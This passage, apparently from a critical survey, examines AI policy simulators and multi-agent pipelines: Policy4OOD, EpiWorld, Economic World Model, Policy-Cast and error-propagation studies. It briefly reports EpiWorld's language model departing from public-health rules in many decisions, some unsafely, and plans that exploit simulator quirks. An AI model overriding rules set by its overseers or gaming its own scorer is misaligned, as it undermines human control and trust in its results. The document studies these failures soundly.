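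One remedy is to start from a list of policies instead of a set of evaluations. The comparison of 1,500 environmental policies that the OECD describes did this, using emissions data to look for effects. Oxford Alumni's *96% OF CLIMATE POLICY SINCE 1998 FAILED* reports that the researchers identified 63 effective cases, and that pricing stood out in developed countries while regulation was the most powerful policy in developing ones. A carbon tax's high score in a rich country may therefore be a poor predictor of how well one would work in a developing country. For innovation policy, SEI could compare OPERA with STIP Compass to see which kinds of policy are rarely evaluated.

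SEI mainly aims to learn which processes go with success, and this could be valuable. Researchers studying teacher evaluation, for instance, attribute most of the disappointing results to poor implementation, not policy design. But OPERA takes its process and results labels from the same report. An evaluator who knows that a programme succeeded may describe its planning more favourably, which would create an apparent link between good planning and success even where none existed. To test for this, researchers would need evidence about the process from before anyone knew the results, such as the original plans and consultation records.

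## Policy4OOD and other simulators that test policies before they are tried

OPERA scores past policies, while trained simulators forecast the effects of policies that a government is still considering. In 2026, researchers published several such simulators for drug deaths, epidemics and national economies. They tested the forecasts against real data, but the recommended policies only inside simulators.

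### How Policy4OOD predicts overdose deaths

About 80,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2023. *Policy4OOD* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that forecasts these deaths state by state and searches for laws that would reduce them. It uses monthly data for the 48 contiguous states from January 2019 to December 2024. The 12 measures for each state are overdose deaths, the unemployment rate, labour force participation, claims for unemployment insurance, drug offences, and seven figures on the population's age and race.

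GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, converts the text of a state's laws into triples, such as "prescription monitoring programme, restricts, opioid prescriptions". Software joins the triples into a knowledge graph, so two laws about the same clinics share a node. A neural network turns each node into a list of numbers that also reflects the nodes around it, then matches that list to the nearest entry in a codebook of typical interventions. All states share the codebook, so similar provisions in two states can get the same entry even if they are worded differently.

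A second network mixes each state's figures with those of the states it borders, because drugs and people cross state lines. A Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, then processes six months of this combined information and predicts deaths in each of the next six. Ma and colleagues write the prediction target as

$$P\left(Y^{(T_h+1:T_h+T_f)} \mid \{Y^{(t)}, X^{(t)}, \mathcal{P}^{(t)}\}_{t=1}^{T_h},\ A\right).$$

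This is the probability of everything before the bar, given everything after it:

- $Y^{(t)}$ is the number of overdose deaths in month $t$.
- $X^{(t)}$ stands for the social and economic measures in that month.
- $\mathcal{P}^{(t)}$ is the set of policy documents for that month.
- $T_h$ is the number of past months the model receives, and $T_f$ the number of months it predicts. Both are six, so $Y^{(T_h+1:T_h+T_f)}$ means deaths in months 7 to 12.
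- The braces collect the values for months 1 to $T_h$.
- $A$ records which states border each other.

The model outputs a single number for each future month, with no range of uncertainty. Laws enter the model only as part of the six months of history it takes as input. To test a proposed law, Ma and colleagues add it to that history and run the forecast again.

### How good the forecasts are

Ma and colleagues trained the model on data from 2019 to 2022, tuned it on the following year, and tested it on 2023–2024. They compared it with nine other neural networks. The errors below must be on a rescaled measure, since no model could predict a state's monthly deaths to within 0.2 deaths.

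| Average error | Policy4OOD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Months 4–6 | 0.206 | 0.217 |
| All six months | 0.167 | 0.175 |
| All six months, in states left out of training | 0.192 | 0.206 |

Policy4OOD forecasts about as well as the best rival for the first three months and about 5% better for the next three. In states left out of training, it does 7% better, but the results of three training runs varied by far more than that. The comparison also leaves out a simple forecast, such as assuming that deaths stay at last month's level, which can be hard to improve on over a few months.

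To find out what the laws contribute, Ma and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model:

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.167 |
| Without economic data | 0.170 |
| Without any laws | 0.179 |
| Without crime data | 0.180 |
| Without age and race data | 0.191 |
| With laws as hand-made codes | 0.240 |
| With another formula for combining neighbouring states | 0.321 |

Removing every law raised the error by about 8%, less than removing age and race did. Most of the model's accuracy therefore comes from information other than policy. That alone doesn't mean laws have little effect, because past deaths already reflect earlier laws.

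The hand-made codes record 14 features, such as the maximum length of a first prescription and whether a law funds a recovery programme. Ma and colleagues conclude from the high error that such codes oversimplify policies. But a model should ideally learn to ignore useless information and do about as well as a model given no laws, whereas here the error was a third higher. This is probably because the model is fragile, having learned from fewer than 2,000 overlapping histories. The knowledge graph may also help partly by identifying the state, since each state has its own combination of laws. Repeating the no-laws test on the states left out of training would show how much this matters.

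### Rewriting Tennessee's history

In April 2021 Tennessee passed H 215, which Ma and colleagues describe as strengthening oversight of addiction treatment and recovery housing. They gave the model data for January to June 2021 with the law changed in three ways, and compared its predictions for the rest of the year with those it made from the true history.

Replacing the law with Kentucky's law on recovery housing lowered predicted deaths by 46 over six months. Removing the original law raised them by 62, and passing it six months earlier also raised them by a large amount.

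Predicted deaths rise both without the law and with more of it, which is odd. Ma and colleagues suggest that regulating treatment too early pushes people towards something more dangerous. That is possible, but a model that responds erratically to its policy input would produce the same pattern. Ma and colleagues also take the 62 extra deaths as a sign that Tennessee's law works, but call the 46 fewer deaths under Kentucky's law "not significantly beneficial". Neither figure has a margin of error. The predicted months also fall within the training period, so the model had already been trained on the true outcomes.

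Ma and colleagues call this kind of result "qualitative". They acknowledge that the model doesn't control for detailed confounding factors, that its figures can't replace causal estimates, and that nobody can check the figures, because nobody observed Tennessee without the law. An analyst could treat the results as a reason to study recovery housing, but a health department couldn't use the figure of 62 deaths to decide whether a law is worth its cost.

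Even the direction of the effect needs some support. Ma and colleagues say the model's credibility here depends on how accurately it forecasts real events, but accurate forecasts can't provide that support, for two reasons.

### Why an accurate forecast can get the effect wrong

States often pass laws because deaths are rising or because officials expect them to rise. In an invented example, health officials in some states learn that a stronger drug is about to arrive and will cause 30 more deaths a month. Those states pass a treatment law that prevents 10 deaths a month, so monthly deaths rise by 20. In the other states, no new drug arrives, no law passes, and deaths stay the same.

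A model that receives the laws but not the officials' warning will learn that deaths rise by 20 a month after the law passes, and its forecasts will be correct. But if an analyst deletes the law from a state where the drug is arriving, the model will predict 20 fewer deaths a month when there would be 10 more, so it gets the sign of the law's effect wrong.

Policy4OOD's data on past deaths and unemployment reduce this problem because they capture some of what officials were reacting to, but they omit warnings, court cases, new federal money and a governor's priorities.

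States also adopt policies together. Suppose every state that passed law A passed law B in the same month, and deaths then fell by 10. One model attributes the whole fall to A, another attributes it to B, and a third splits it equally. All three fit the records equally well, but for a state that wants to pass only A, they predict falls of 10, 0 and 5. More data of the same kind can't show which is right. Policy4OOD combines laws in one knowledge graph, which represents the combination more fully but doesn't separate the effects.

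In the earlier causal-graph notation, with $H$ for a state's history and $A$ for the policy, a forecaster estimates $P(Y \mid H, A)$, while a minister needs $P(Y \mid H, do(A))$. According to *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), the first can replace the second only if a valid argument identifies the causal effect and there are enough cases of each action in similar circumstances. Policy4OOD has no such argument and too few cases. Its dataset contains only one law from Tennessee, for example.

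*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), a paper on capacity planning, gives further requirements for a simulator built from past records. The analyst must be able to replay outside conditions unchanged under the new policy, and the simulated response to the policy must be close to the real one. Policy4OOD replays unemployment and other conditions unchanged, but Ma and colleagues give employment support as an example of how a policy can reduce overdoses. With unemployment fixed, the simulator would miss that part of the benefit.

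Researchers could test a simulator on policies whose effects a randomised trial or a good natural experiment has already measured. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on simulated online communities, proposes a standard of this kind, under which a simulator is adequate if its outcome rates with and without an intervention are close to the real ones. Until researchers have done such tests, analysts should label every result "in simulation".

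### Searching for the best policy

Policy4OOD can also search for the laws predicted to result in the fewest deaths. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of policies. The program follows a promising branch, adds a policy, runs the simulator, and uses the result to decide which branches to explore next. Even if a state passes at most one of seven laws in each of six periods, there are $8^6$, or about 262,000, possible sequences. A search limited to 1,000 simulations avoids trying them all.

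Ma and colleagues ran Policy4OOD for two states, giving it five laws from elsewhere plus each state's own. For Tennessee, it selected H 215, which the state had actually passed. For Virginia, it selected Pennsylvania's budget act and a West Virginia law reorganising that state's drug policy office, instead of Virginia's own laws on peer recovery specialists and certified recovery housing.

The search's match with Tennessee's legislature is weak evidence of quality, because the legislature may have chosen badly and the law was already in the model's training data for Tennessee. For Virginia, Ma and colleagues suggest that investing in administration may reduce deaths more durably than funding services directly, but a six-month forecast can't test durability. Virginia also can't pass Pennsylvania's budget, so an official would have to guess which of the budget's many provisions affected the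 model's forecast, and external validity would still be an open question.

Searching adds an error of its own, because the policy with the best prediction is often one whose prediction happens to be too favourable. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 units. The apparent winner will look better than it is by an average of

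$$\sigma \times m_n = 5 \times 1.87 \approx 9.3 \text{ units},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. All of the apparent advantage is error, and it grows with the number of policies:

| Policies compared | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 units |
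| 5 | 5.8 units |
| 20 | 9.3 units |
| 100 | 12.5 units |
| 1,000 | 16.2 units |

Searching can still help when the policies' true values differ. If those values also have a standard deviation of 5, the winner among 20 will look 13.2 units better than average but will actually be 6.6 units better. It is a good choice, but the minister should expect half the predicted benefit.

Running the same simulator again averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct any systematic errors in how the simulator scores a policy. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, lists robustness to such bias as one of the conditions for their success. The best check is to score the chosen policy using evidence or another model whose errors are unrelated to the simulator's.

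### Where researchers scored the plans

Three other projects combine a simulator with language models that propose policies. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each US state a language model that decides how to spread incoming travellers over several weeks. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose public health measures such as masks and closures. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses one to set taxes and pension rules.

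| System | Headline result | Where the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Virginia | Fewer deaths than under the laws Virginia passed | In the simulator that chose the laws |
| Shi and colleagues | 39.0% fewer infections and 27.0% fewer deaths than under actual policies | In the epidemic model that the agents planned with |
| Memon and colleagues, real US data | 59.3% fewer hospitalisations than under past policies | In the simulator used for planning |
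| Memon and colleagues, artificial COVID data | 22.0% fewer hospitalisations | In the simulator used for planning, then in the one that had generated the data (25.5%) |
| Mi and colleagues, taxes | GDP 8.89% higher than with direct advice, or 10.29% in an epidemic | In the simulator used for planning |

These figures are simulation results, not measurements of what would have happened in the United States. In Shi and colleagues' main experiments, for example, the agents only changed the weeks in which people travelled, without reducing the total number of travellers. The estimate that this could have prevented more than a third of infections depends entirely on how their model represents the spread of disease between states.

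### EpiWorld: public health rules and lessons that didn't transfer

EpiWorld's simulator learns from weekly records how cases, hospitalisations and deaths respond to measures in each state and its neighbours. A language model proposes measures, the simulator predicts their results, and a further step draws "lessons" from the outcomes to guide later decisions. A typical lesson adjusts the estimated severity of an outbreak in a certain kind of state.

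The system also contains rules from public health bodies such as the World Health Organization. These rules set the strictest measures allowed at each stage of an epidemic, fix the order in which groups receive vaccines, and require legal authority for a lockdown. Lessons can't change these rules. The rules are useful because officials can read them and object to them, unlike the numbers inside a neural network.

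However, only 59% of 2,640 decisions on real US data stayed within the rules. In another 39%, the model kept masks and testing in place after the rules called for relaxing them, which Memon and colleagues regard as a minor burden. The remaining 2% departed from the rules in unsafe ways, and the system flagged them for a person to approve.

The 59.3% result applies to eight weeks of the Omicron wave in early 2022. It counts only hospitalisations, so closing schools carries no penalty in the score. At least one rival method, ADIOS, was trained with a penalty for strict measures, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. The rivals also learnt from the same simulator, so their lower scores don't show that they would do worse in a real epidemic.

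The simulator's forecasts for Omicron are also less impressive than the paper suggests. Memon and colleagues report that EpiWorld had the lowest error for the peak on all three of their datasets when conditions differed from the training data. But in their results table, EpiWorld's error on the real data was 0.41, compared with 0.31 for epidemia, an established statistical model fitted in advance to earlier records. Five copies of the simulator disagreed more when the errors were larger, which gave some warning of unreliable forecasts. However, their 95% ranges contained the true outcome only about 68% of the time.

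Memon and colleagues recognised that a plan might merely exploit quirks of the simulator and, to their credit, tested for this. They had trained one version on artificial COVID data from a standard epidemic model, so they could run the plans in that original model. All six methods kept their order, and EpiWorld's plan did slightly better than predicted, so selection error was not a serious problem in that experiment. The learned simulator copied the original well, but both could be wrong about real epidemics in the same way. The same check is impossible for the real US data, because no model generated it.

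On the artificial data, when conditions stayed the same, lessons from California and New York reduced hospitalisations in other states by a further 9.0%. But applying lessons from the real Omicron wave to an artificial first wave raised average hospitalisations by 12.1%, from 35.3 to 39.6 per 100,000. Nevada accounted for four fifths of the increase, and two of the five states improved slightly.

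The paper gives two explanations. The main text says that extra restrictions achieved little during Omicron, so the lesson was to expect less from them, which was bad advice for a first wave in a population without immunity. An appendix adds that the simulator for the real data overestimated Omicron hospitalisations, and the lesson corrected this by lowering the estimate. The simulator for the artificial data underestimated hospitalisations, so the same correction increased its error. If the appendix is right, the lesson compensated for a fault in the simulator, and a health ministry that read it as a finding about Omicron would be misled.

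### Economic World Model: better plans for a simulated economy

Mi and colleagues combine a neural network with standard economic equations. The network, trained on US household surveys from 2014 to 2018, predicts how much each household spends and works. The equations, which cover firms, banks and government, calculate the resulting output, wages and debt, which then affect the households' next choices. The researchers adjusted the equations to fit the economy of 2015–2019.

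The model's predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital. But its forecasts missed the contraction of 2020, and it predicts changes in people's working hours poorly. Its error on working hours was 94% of the standard deviation of the real changes, so it explained only about 11% of the variation.

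That weakness matters a lot for the planning experiment. DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese language model, chose tax policies either directly or after testing candidates in the simulator. With the simulator, it chose lower and less progressive income taxes. In the simulation, households then worked 13.29% more hours by 2025 than under the policies it chose directly, and GDP was 8.89% higher. The main gain therefore depends on how people change their working hours when taxes change.

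The experiment also gave one planner a large advantage, because the simulator scored both sets of policies but only that planner could consult it beforehand. Mi and colleagues show that planning with a simulator finds policies that do well in that simulator, but they would need a different test to show that it finds better policies for the United States.

Economists have known of a related problem since 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so patterns recorded under one policy may not hold under another. Mi and colleagues discuss this critique and trained the network to predict how households adjust to new circumstances. But it learnt these adjustments from surveys taken under past tax systems, which may include nothing comparable to a large tax reform.

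The choice of simulator can change even the direction of a policy's predicted effect. Mi and colleagues simulated a burst of early government borrowing in their own model and in an older one based on Mark Gertler's work from 1999. Consumption rose in both, but output rose by 0.1% in their model and fell by 0.5% in the older one. They acknowledge that the comparison can't establish which model is correct.

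People also have to choose the simulator's goal. When Mi and colleagues made social welfare the goal instead of GDP, the planner set higher, more progressive taxes, and GDP ended 11.11% lower than under direct advice.

### PPCR-IM: a graph of possible consequences

*PPCR-IM* (Song and Li, 2026) describes an alternative that predicts the direction of a policy's effects but not their size. A language model lists the policy's likely consequences, then the consequences of those, and joins them with arrows into a graph. It then marks which of 19 indicators, such as employment and public debt, would rise, fall or change in an unclear direction. An official can follow the arrows and dispute any of them, which a neural simulator doesn't allow. On 1,027 past policies, the system flagged 90% of the indicators that governments had emphasised and 60% of the others that experts considered relevant. GPT-5.1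 without a graph flagged 85% and 35%. But neither measure counts false alarms, so a system that flagged all 19 indicators every time would score 100% on both. The scores also don't reflect whether an indicator actually rose or fell. Song and Li describe the output as hypotheses, and it could serve well as a checklist of side effects to investigate.

### Policy-Cast: testing predictions against dated records

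Policy-Cast comes closer to a test against real events, though on a narrower question than what a policy achieves. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations and national strategies, and 711 expert analyses of them. Language models predict whether a bill will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose.

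The models are supposed to receive only what was known before the decision. Each policy is dated, and the researchers use later evidence only to score the answers. For the questions about who is affected, the examples come from before 2024 and the test policies from 2024 onwards. The models receive a title and summary of at most 900 characters, but not the expert analyses. Software removes phrases such as "signed into law" and "vetoed" from this text.

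Some later information still reaches the models. The researchers took the dated events they supply as background from published analyses, and 229 of the 289 events with a verified quotation cite an analysis that appeared after the bill. The models may also remember outcomes from their training. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data supposedly ends in September 2021, gave the right details for four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards. Newer models would know more, so the cleanest test would be to record forecasts for pending bills and wait for the results.

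To predict whether bills pass, the researchers used 99 bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of passed bills that a method predicts correctly and the share of failed bills that it predicts correctly. Predicting that every bill fails would be right for 62% of these bills but would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50.

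| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Rule using only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| Language model with text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several models whose views another call combines | 0.96 |

A rule that used one fact beat the language model that had the bill's text, because Congress passes very few AI bills. Without that comparison, the score of 0.80 would look respectable. The score of 0.89 is only slightly better than the rule's, and some of the gain may come from the later analyses. The score of 0.96 is the least trustworthy because it relies on models trained after 64% of the bills.

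Predicting who is affected proved harder. Le and colleagues used 153 policies and 34 roles, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs. A typical policy affected about 14% of the roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had extracted the correct answers from the expert analyses, so a high score means that the predictions matched what experts wrote, as Claude interpreted it, and nobody measured the actual gains and losses.

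The researchers compared two ways of asking. A joint prompt listed all 34 roles and asked a neutral analyst which were affected. In the other version, 34 separate agents each played one role and answered for themselves. The scores are F1, the measure used earlier for STIP Compass, averaged over both answers in the case of gain or loss:

| Model | Who is affected: joint | Separate | Gain or loss: joint | Separate |
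|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

In the first comparison, the separate agents scored barely higher than the roughly 0.25 that would come from marking all 34 roles as affected by every policy. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to context. A model with the whole list can compare chipmakers with hospitals and pick the roles that a bill affects most, while an agent that plays only the hospital cannot make that comparison. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02.

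The context explanation is plausible, but separating the roles also changed the point of view. The joint prompt asked for a neutral analyst's view, while each separate agent had to reason only from its own interests. An agent playing a lobbyist may well find that every bill matters to it. Asking a neutral analyst about one role at a time would show which change was responsible.

Fine-tuning on examples helped more than either way of prompting. With 12 broader categories, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.62 on identifying who is affected after fine-tuning, while the best larger model scored 0.43 without fine-tuning. As with the Chinese policy documents, a few hundred relevant examples helped more than a bigger model. Some of that gain may come from the model learning how the automatic labels work, and six policy titles appeared in both the training and test data.

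Longer discussions between agents didn't reliably improve the predictions either. The researchers took 121 proposals that simulated actors had accepted from each other, and reran each decision from the same starting point. The actors took the suggested action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the full argument for it, and 40.5% when the action was merely listed as an option. The arguments had no detectable effect beyond mentioning the idea, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate negotiations. A ministry that simulates how companies would respond to a bill may likewise get whichever responses its own prompt suggested.

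## An experiment on how a wrong figure passes through a four-step pipeline

Developers usually test a pipeline one step at a time, but an official needs to know how often the final output is right. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, give the simplest estimate. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent, and nothing later repairs them, then

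$$P(\text{every step right}) = p^n.$$

At 99% per step, a pipeline of ten steps is right 90.4% of the time, and one of 100 steps only 36.6%.

OPERA summarises reports and then labels the summaries, and each step agreed with people about 85% of the time. The formula gives 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, so about 28 labels in 100 would involve an error in the summary, the labelling, or both. The estimate is rough because the figure for the summaries comes from only four documents.

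With two steps, the independence assumption makes little difference. If both steps always failed on the same items, 85% of the labels would be sound, and if their failures never overlapped, 70% would be. With 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 99%, so the figure of 36.6% depends almost entirely on the assumption.

In practice, errors cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents worked on programming, computer-use and science tasks. One wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, but the runs that do go wrong contain more of them. For 20 steps with an average error rate of 5%, the formula gives 36% of runs with no errors, but the share rises to 51% if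 each error makes the next step 12 times more likely to fail.

If later steps fix half of all errors, a 99% success rate per step becomes in effect 99.5%, and 100 steps succeed 61% of the time instead of 37%. When Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks for agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success rates held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, rather than declining smoothly as the formula predicts.

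### Planting 346 wrong figures

The formula also can't show which errors reach the reader. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, investigated this by planting errors in a pipeline and following them. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Their pipeline analyses companies' finances with four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

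- The Researcher copies figures from a company's official filings.
- The Analyst calculates changes and ratios from the Researcher's figures.
- The Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
- The Reviewer checks that the report is consistent with itself, without seeing the filings.

The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with expert answers. Once the Researcher had finished, software altered two or three figures in its output for each question, 346 in all. The software raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

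Singh and Pawar then tried two ways of detecting the errors in each agent's text. GPT-4o acted as a judge, flagging suspicious claims without any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
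| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors in the final report. Nearly all the decline happened when the Analyst and the Writer reworked the figures, and the Reviewer's editing made little difference.

The judge's scores are hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar don't report how often it flagged correct figures. A judge that flagged half the numbers in a report would catch many errors, but it would also flag too many correct figures to be useful to an official.

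They also tried other models as judges of the Researcher's text. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Singh and Pawar call the limit on detection structural, since no amount of reasoning can expose a wrong but plausible number without the source. That is largely true, and the models did miss altered dollar amounts more often than altered percentages, which tended to look absurd.

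### One figure on its way to the report

Singh and Pawar illustrate the decline with Boeing's cost of goods sold, what the company spends to make its products. The true figure in the example is \$63.1 billion, but the Researcher's text gives \$71.2 billion. At this point, anyone with the filing can find the error by comparing the two numbers.

The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. The filing doesn't contain the number 8.3, so a checker has to work out which two figures it came from, look up both and redo the calculation. The example's numbers imply that the previous year's cost was about \$65.7 billion. With the true figure, costs would have fallen by 4% instead of rising.

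The Writer then reports that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions, giving a cause for a rise that didn't happen. To refute this claim, a checker must first notice that it depends on a calculation, and the claim may sound right because supply chains really were disrupted. The Reviewer approves the report as well reasoned, and the reasoning does follow from the wrong number.

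The same could easily happen in the labour ministry's pipeline. Suppose the extraction step records that youth unemployment fell from 18% to 11% after a subsidy, but the evaluation gives the later rate as 14%. The comparison step then ranks the subsidy above training, and the briefing includes the explanation that employers respond well to simple incentives. The 11% figure may not appear in the briefing at all.

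### Checks at the end and at each handover

For their main comparison, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it three ways: without checks, with a number matcher after the Reviewer, and with a matcher at each of the three handovers. The handover checks marked wrong values and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Checks at each handover |
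|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error left | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. The experiment doesn't support that, because the end check could only record errors in a finished report, not correct them. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is therefore probably random variation between runs, and the experiment compares correcting errors with not correcting them.

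A final check that could send the report back might have worked quite well, because the number matcher found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's text in the earlier test. Checking early still has a clear advantage. The matcher found 91.9% of the errors in the Researcher's text, and correcting an error at that point avoids redoing the later steps.

The share of reports with a wrong conclusion could be higher than the survival figures in all three columns. Singh and Pawar seem to have counted an error as surviving if software could find the altered number in the final text. This would explain why 39% of the errors disappeared even without checks, since a short report leaves out many figures. But an error would also count as gone if the report dropped the \$71.2 billion and kept the 8.3% rise, which is the kind of error that is hardest to catch.

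The handover checks seem to have made the reports slightly worse to read. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one, which left a gap. But the quality scores measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report about a false figure could get full marks. The scores were also noisy, since reports that went through the end check scored 0.28 higher than those with no checks, even though the end check didn't change the reports.

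### Why the three checks don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for how many errors get through a series of checks. They call the share that a check misses its escape rate, $s_k$, and multiply:

$$P(\text{survival}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors will get past all three checks. In the experiment, 23.1% did, more than twice the predicted share.

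The check after the Researcher caught 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. The check after the Analyst caught 179 of the 346. Multiplying the percentages works only if this check caught the same share of the 85 missed errors, or about 44. But the two later checks together caught only five of those 85, because they mostly caught the same errors as the first.

| | Formula | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
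| Missed by the first check | 85 | 85 |
| Of those, caught by a later check | 48 | 5 |
| Missed by all three | 37 | 80 |

The correct calculation uses the escape rate among errors that have already escaped the first check. Of those 85 errors, 80 (94%) also escaped the two later checks, and 0.246 × 0.94 gives the observed 23.1%.

Singh and Pawar instead compare their prediction with the 16.2% survival rate, and attribute the gap to reformatted and rounded numbers. But survival is a different quantity, since some errors that pass every check later drop out of the text. Formatting may well explain why the checks overlap so much, because a program that can't recognise that "71200" in a table of millions means \$71.2 billion will probably fail again at the next handover.

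The overlap also undermines the 89.3% rate for the last check, which Singh and Pawar take as proof that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. Earlier checks had already removed most of the errors, so the last check had few left to find.

The same problem affects voting, which Patel and colleagues recommend. If five models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if 2% of documents contain a badly laid out table that every model misreads, the majority will be wrong at least 2% of the time, however many models vote. So adding a check that fails for different reasons helps much more than repeating the same check.

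### How far the results apply to policy work

Three features of the experiment probably make the checks look better than they would in a ministry.

The number matcher had access to the right answers and, in the detection test, also to the Researcher's text from before the errors were planted. A policy pipeline has only the source documents and has to determine what they contain.

The planted errors were also easy to recognise as wrong, because the altered number usually appeared nowhere in the filing. But language models often copy a real number from the wrong row or year. If the Researcher had reported Boeing's costs for the previous year, a program that checks whether the number appears in the filing would have accepted it. Singh and Pawar also didn't test omissions or changes of less than 5%.

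Finance also suits this kind of check because its facts are mostly numbers. A matcher can't determine whether a law "requires" or "encourages" employers to hire apprentices.

On the other hand, the experiment used older models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and a current model in the Analyst's role might notice that a figure looks odd. But it would still have no filing to compare the figure with, so better models alone wouldn't remove the problem.

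### Errors in the plan

Singh and Pawar planted their errors after the first step, so they assumed that the pipeline was answering the right question. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied failures that begin earlier. In each pipeline, a Planner proposed an answer, an Executor worked on the task with that answer in view, and a Critic could revise the result. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles in eight combinations and tested them with multiple-choice questions on code, logic and school exams.

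Barrak found that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with the Planner. Its error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on code to 40.5% for GPT-4o on exam questions. The later agents spoiled correct answers at rates of only 0.25% to 1.9%.

The finding partly results from how Barrak assigned blame. Barrak blamed the Planner for every wrong final answer unless a later agent had turned a right answer into a wrong one. If a question was too hard for all three models, the Planner was blamed because it went first. Since this Planner proposed a complete answer, the study is more about wrong first answers than about plans.

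Later agents also corrected many of those first answers. With GPT-4o as the Planner on exam questions, 213 of 526 first answers were wrong but only 84 final answers were, so the later agents corrected at least 129. Of the 84 failures, 60 came from the pipeline in which GPT-4o played all three roles and 24 from the one in which Claude and Gemini followed it. A second model with different weaknesses seems to catch errors much better than a copy of the first.

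Other studies do support the broader point that early planning mistakes cause most of the problems. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes and found that invalid actions were the most common kind, but most of these resulted from earlier errors. The mistakes that started a failure were usually in reasoning and planning. Wang and colleagues similarly found that planning errors tended to arise early and lead to further errors.

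In a policy pipeline, the plan defines the problem and what to search for. Suppose the ministry's software defines youth unemployment as the share of all young people without a job, which includes students. It will then favour countries with few students, even if every figure it extracts is correct. Checking the figures against their sources would not reveal the mistake, but an official who read the definition would probably notice it.

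### REPA: measuring how each agent passes errors on

Singh and Pawar's formula treats an error as either caught or not, and needs new measurements for every pipeline. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes REPA, a model that uses the way each agent responds to errors to predict how far an error will spread.

They run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From these scores they estimate two numbers for each agent $k$. The first, $a_k$, is how much of a change in the previous agent's output reaches its input. The second, $m_k$, is how much of a change in its input reaches its output. For three agents in a row and an initial change of size $z$ in the first one's input, the predicted change in the final answer is

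$$\hat{y} = m_3\,a_3\,m_2\,a_2\,m_1\,z.$$

If each $m$ is 0.7 and each $a$ is 0.9, about 28% of the change reaches the end. An agent that tends to correct errors has a low $m$, and one that exaggerates them has an $m$ above 1. The full model replaces these numbers with matrices to track four kinds of error at once, and it adds up the contributions when an error can travel by several routes.

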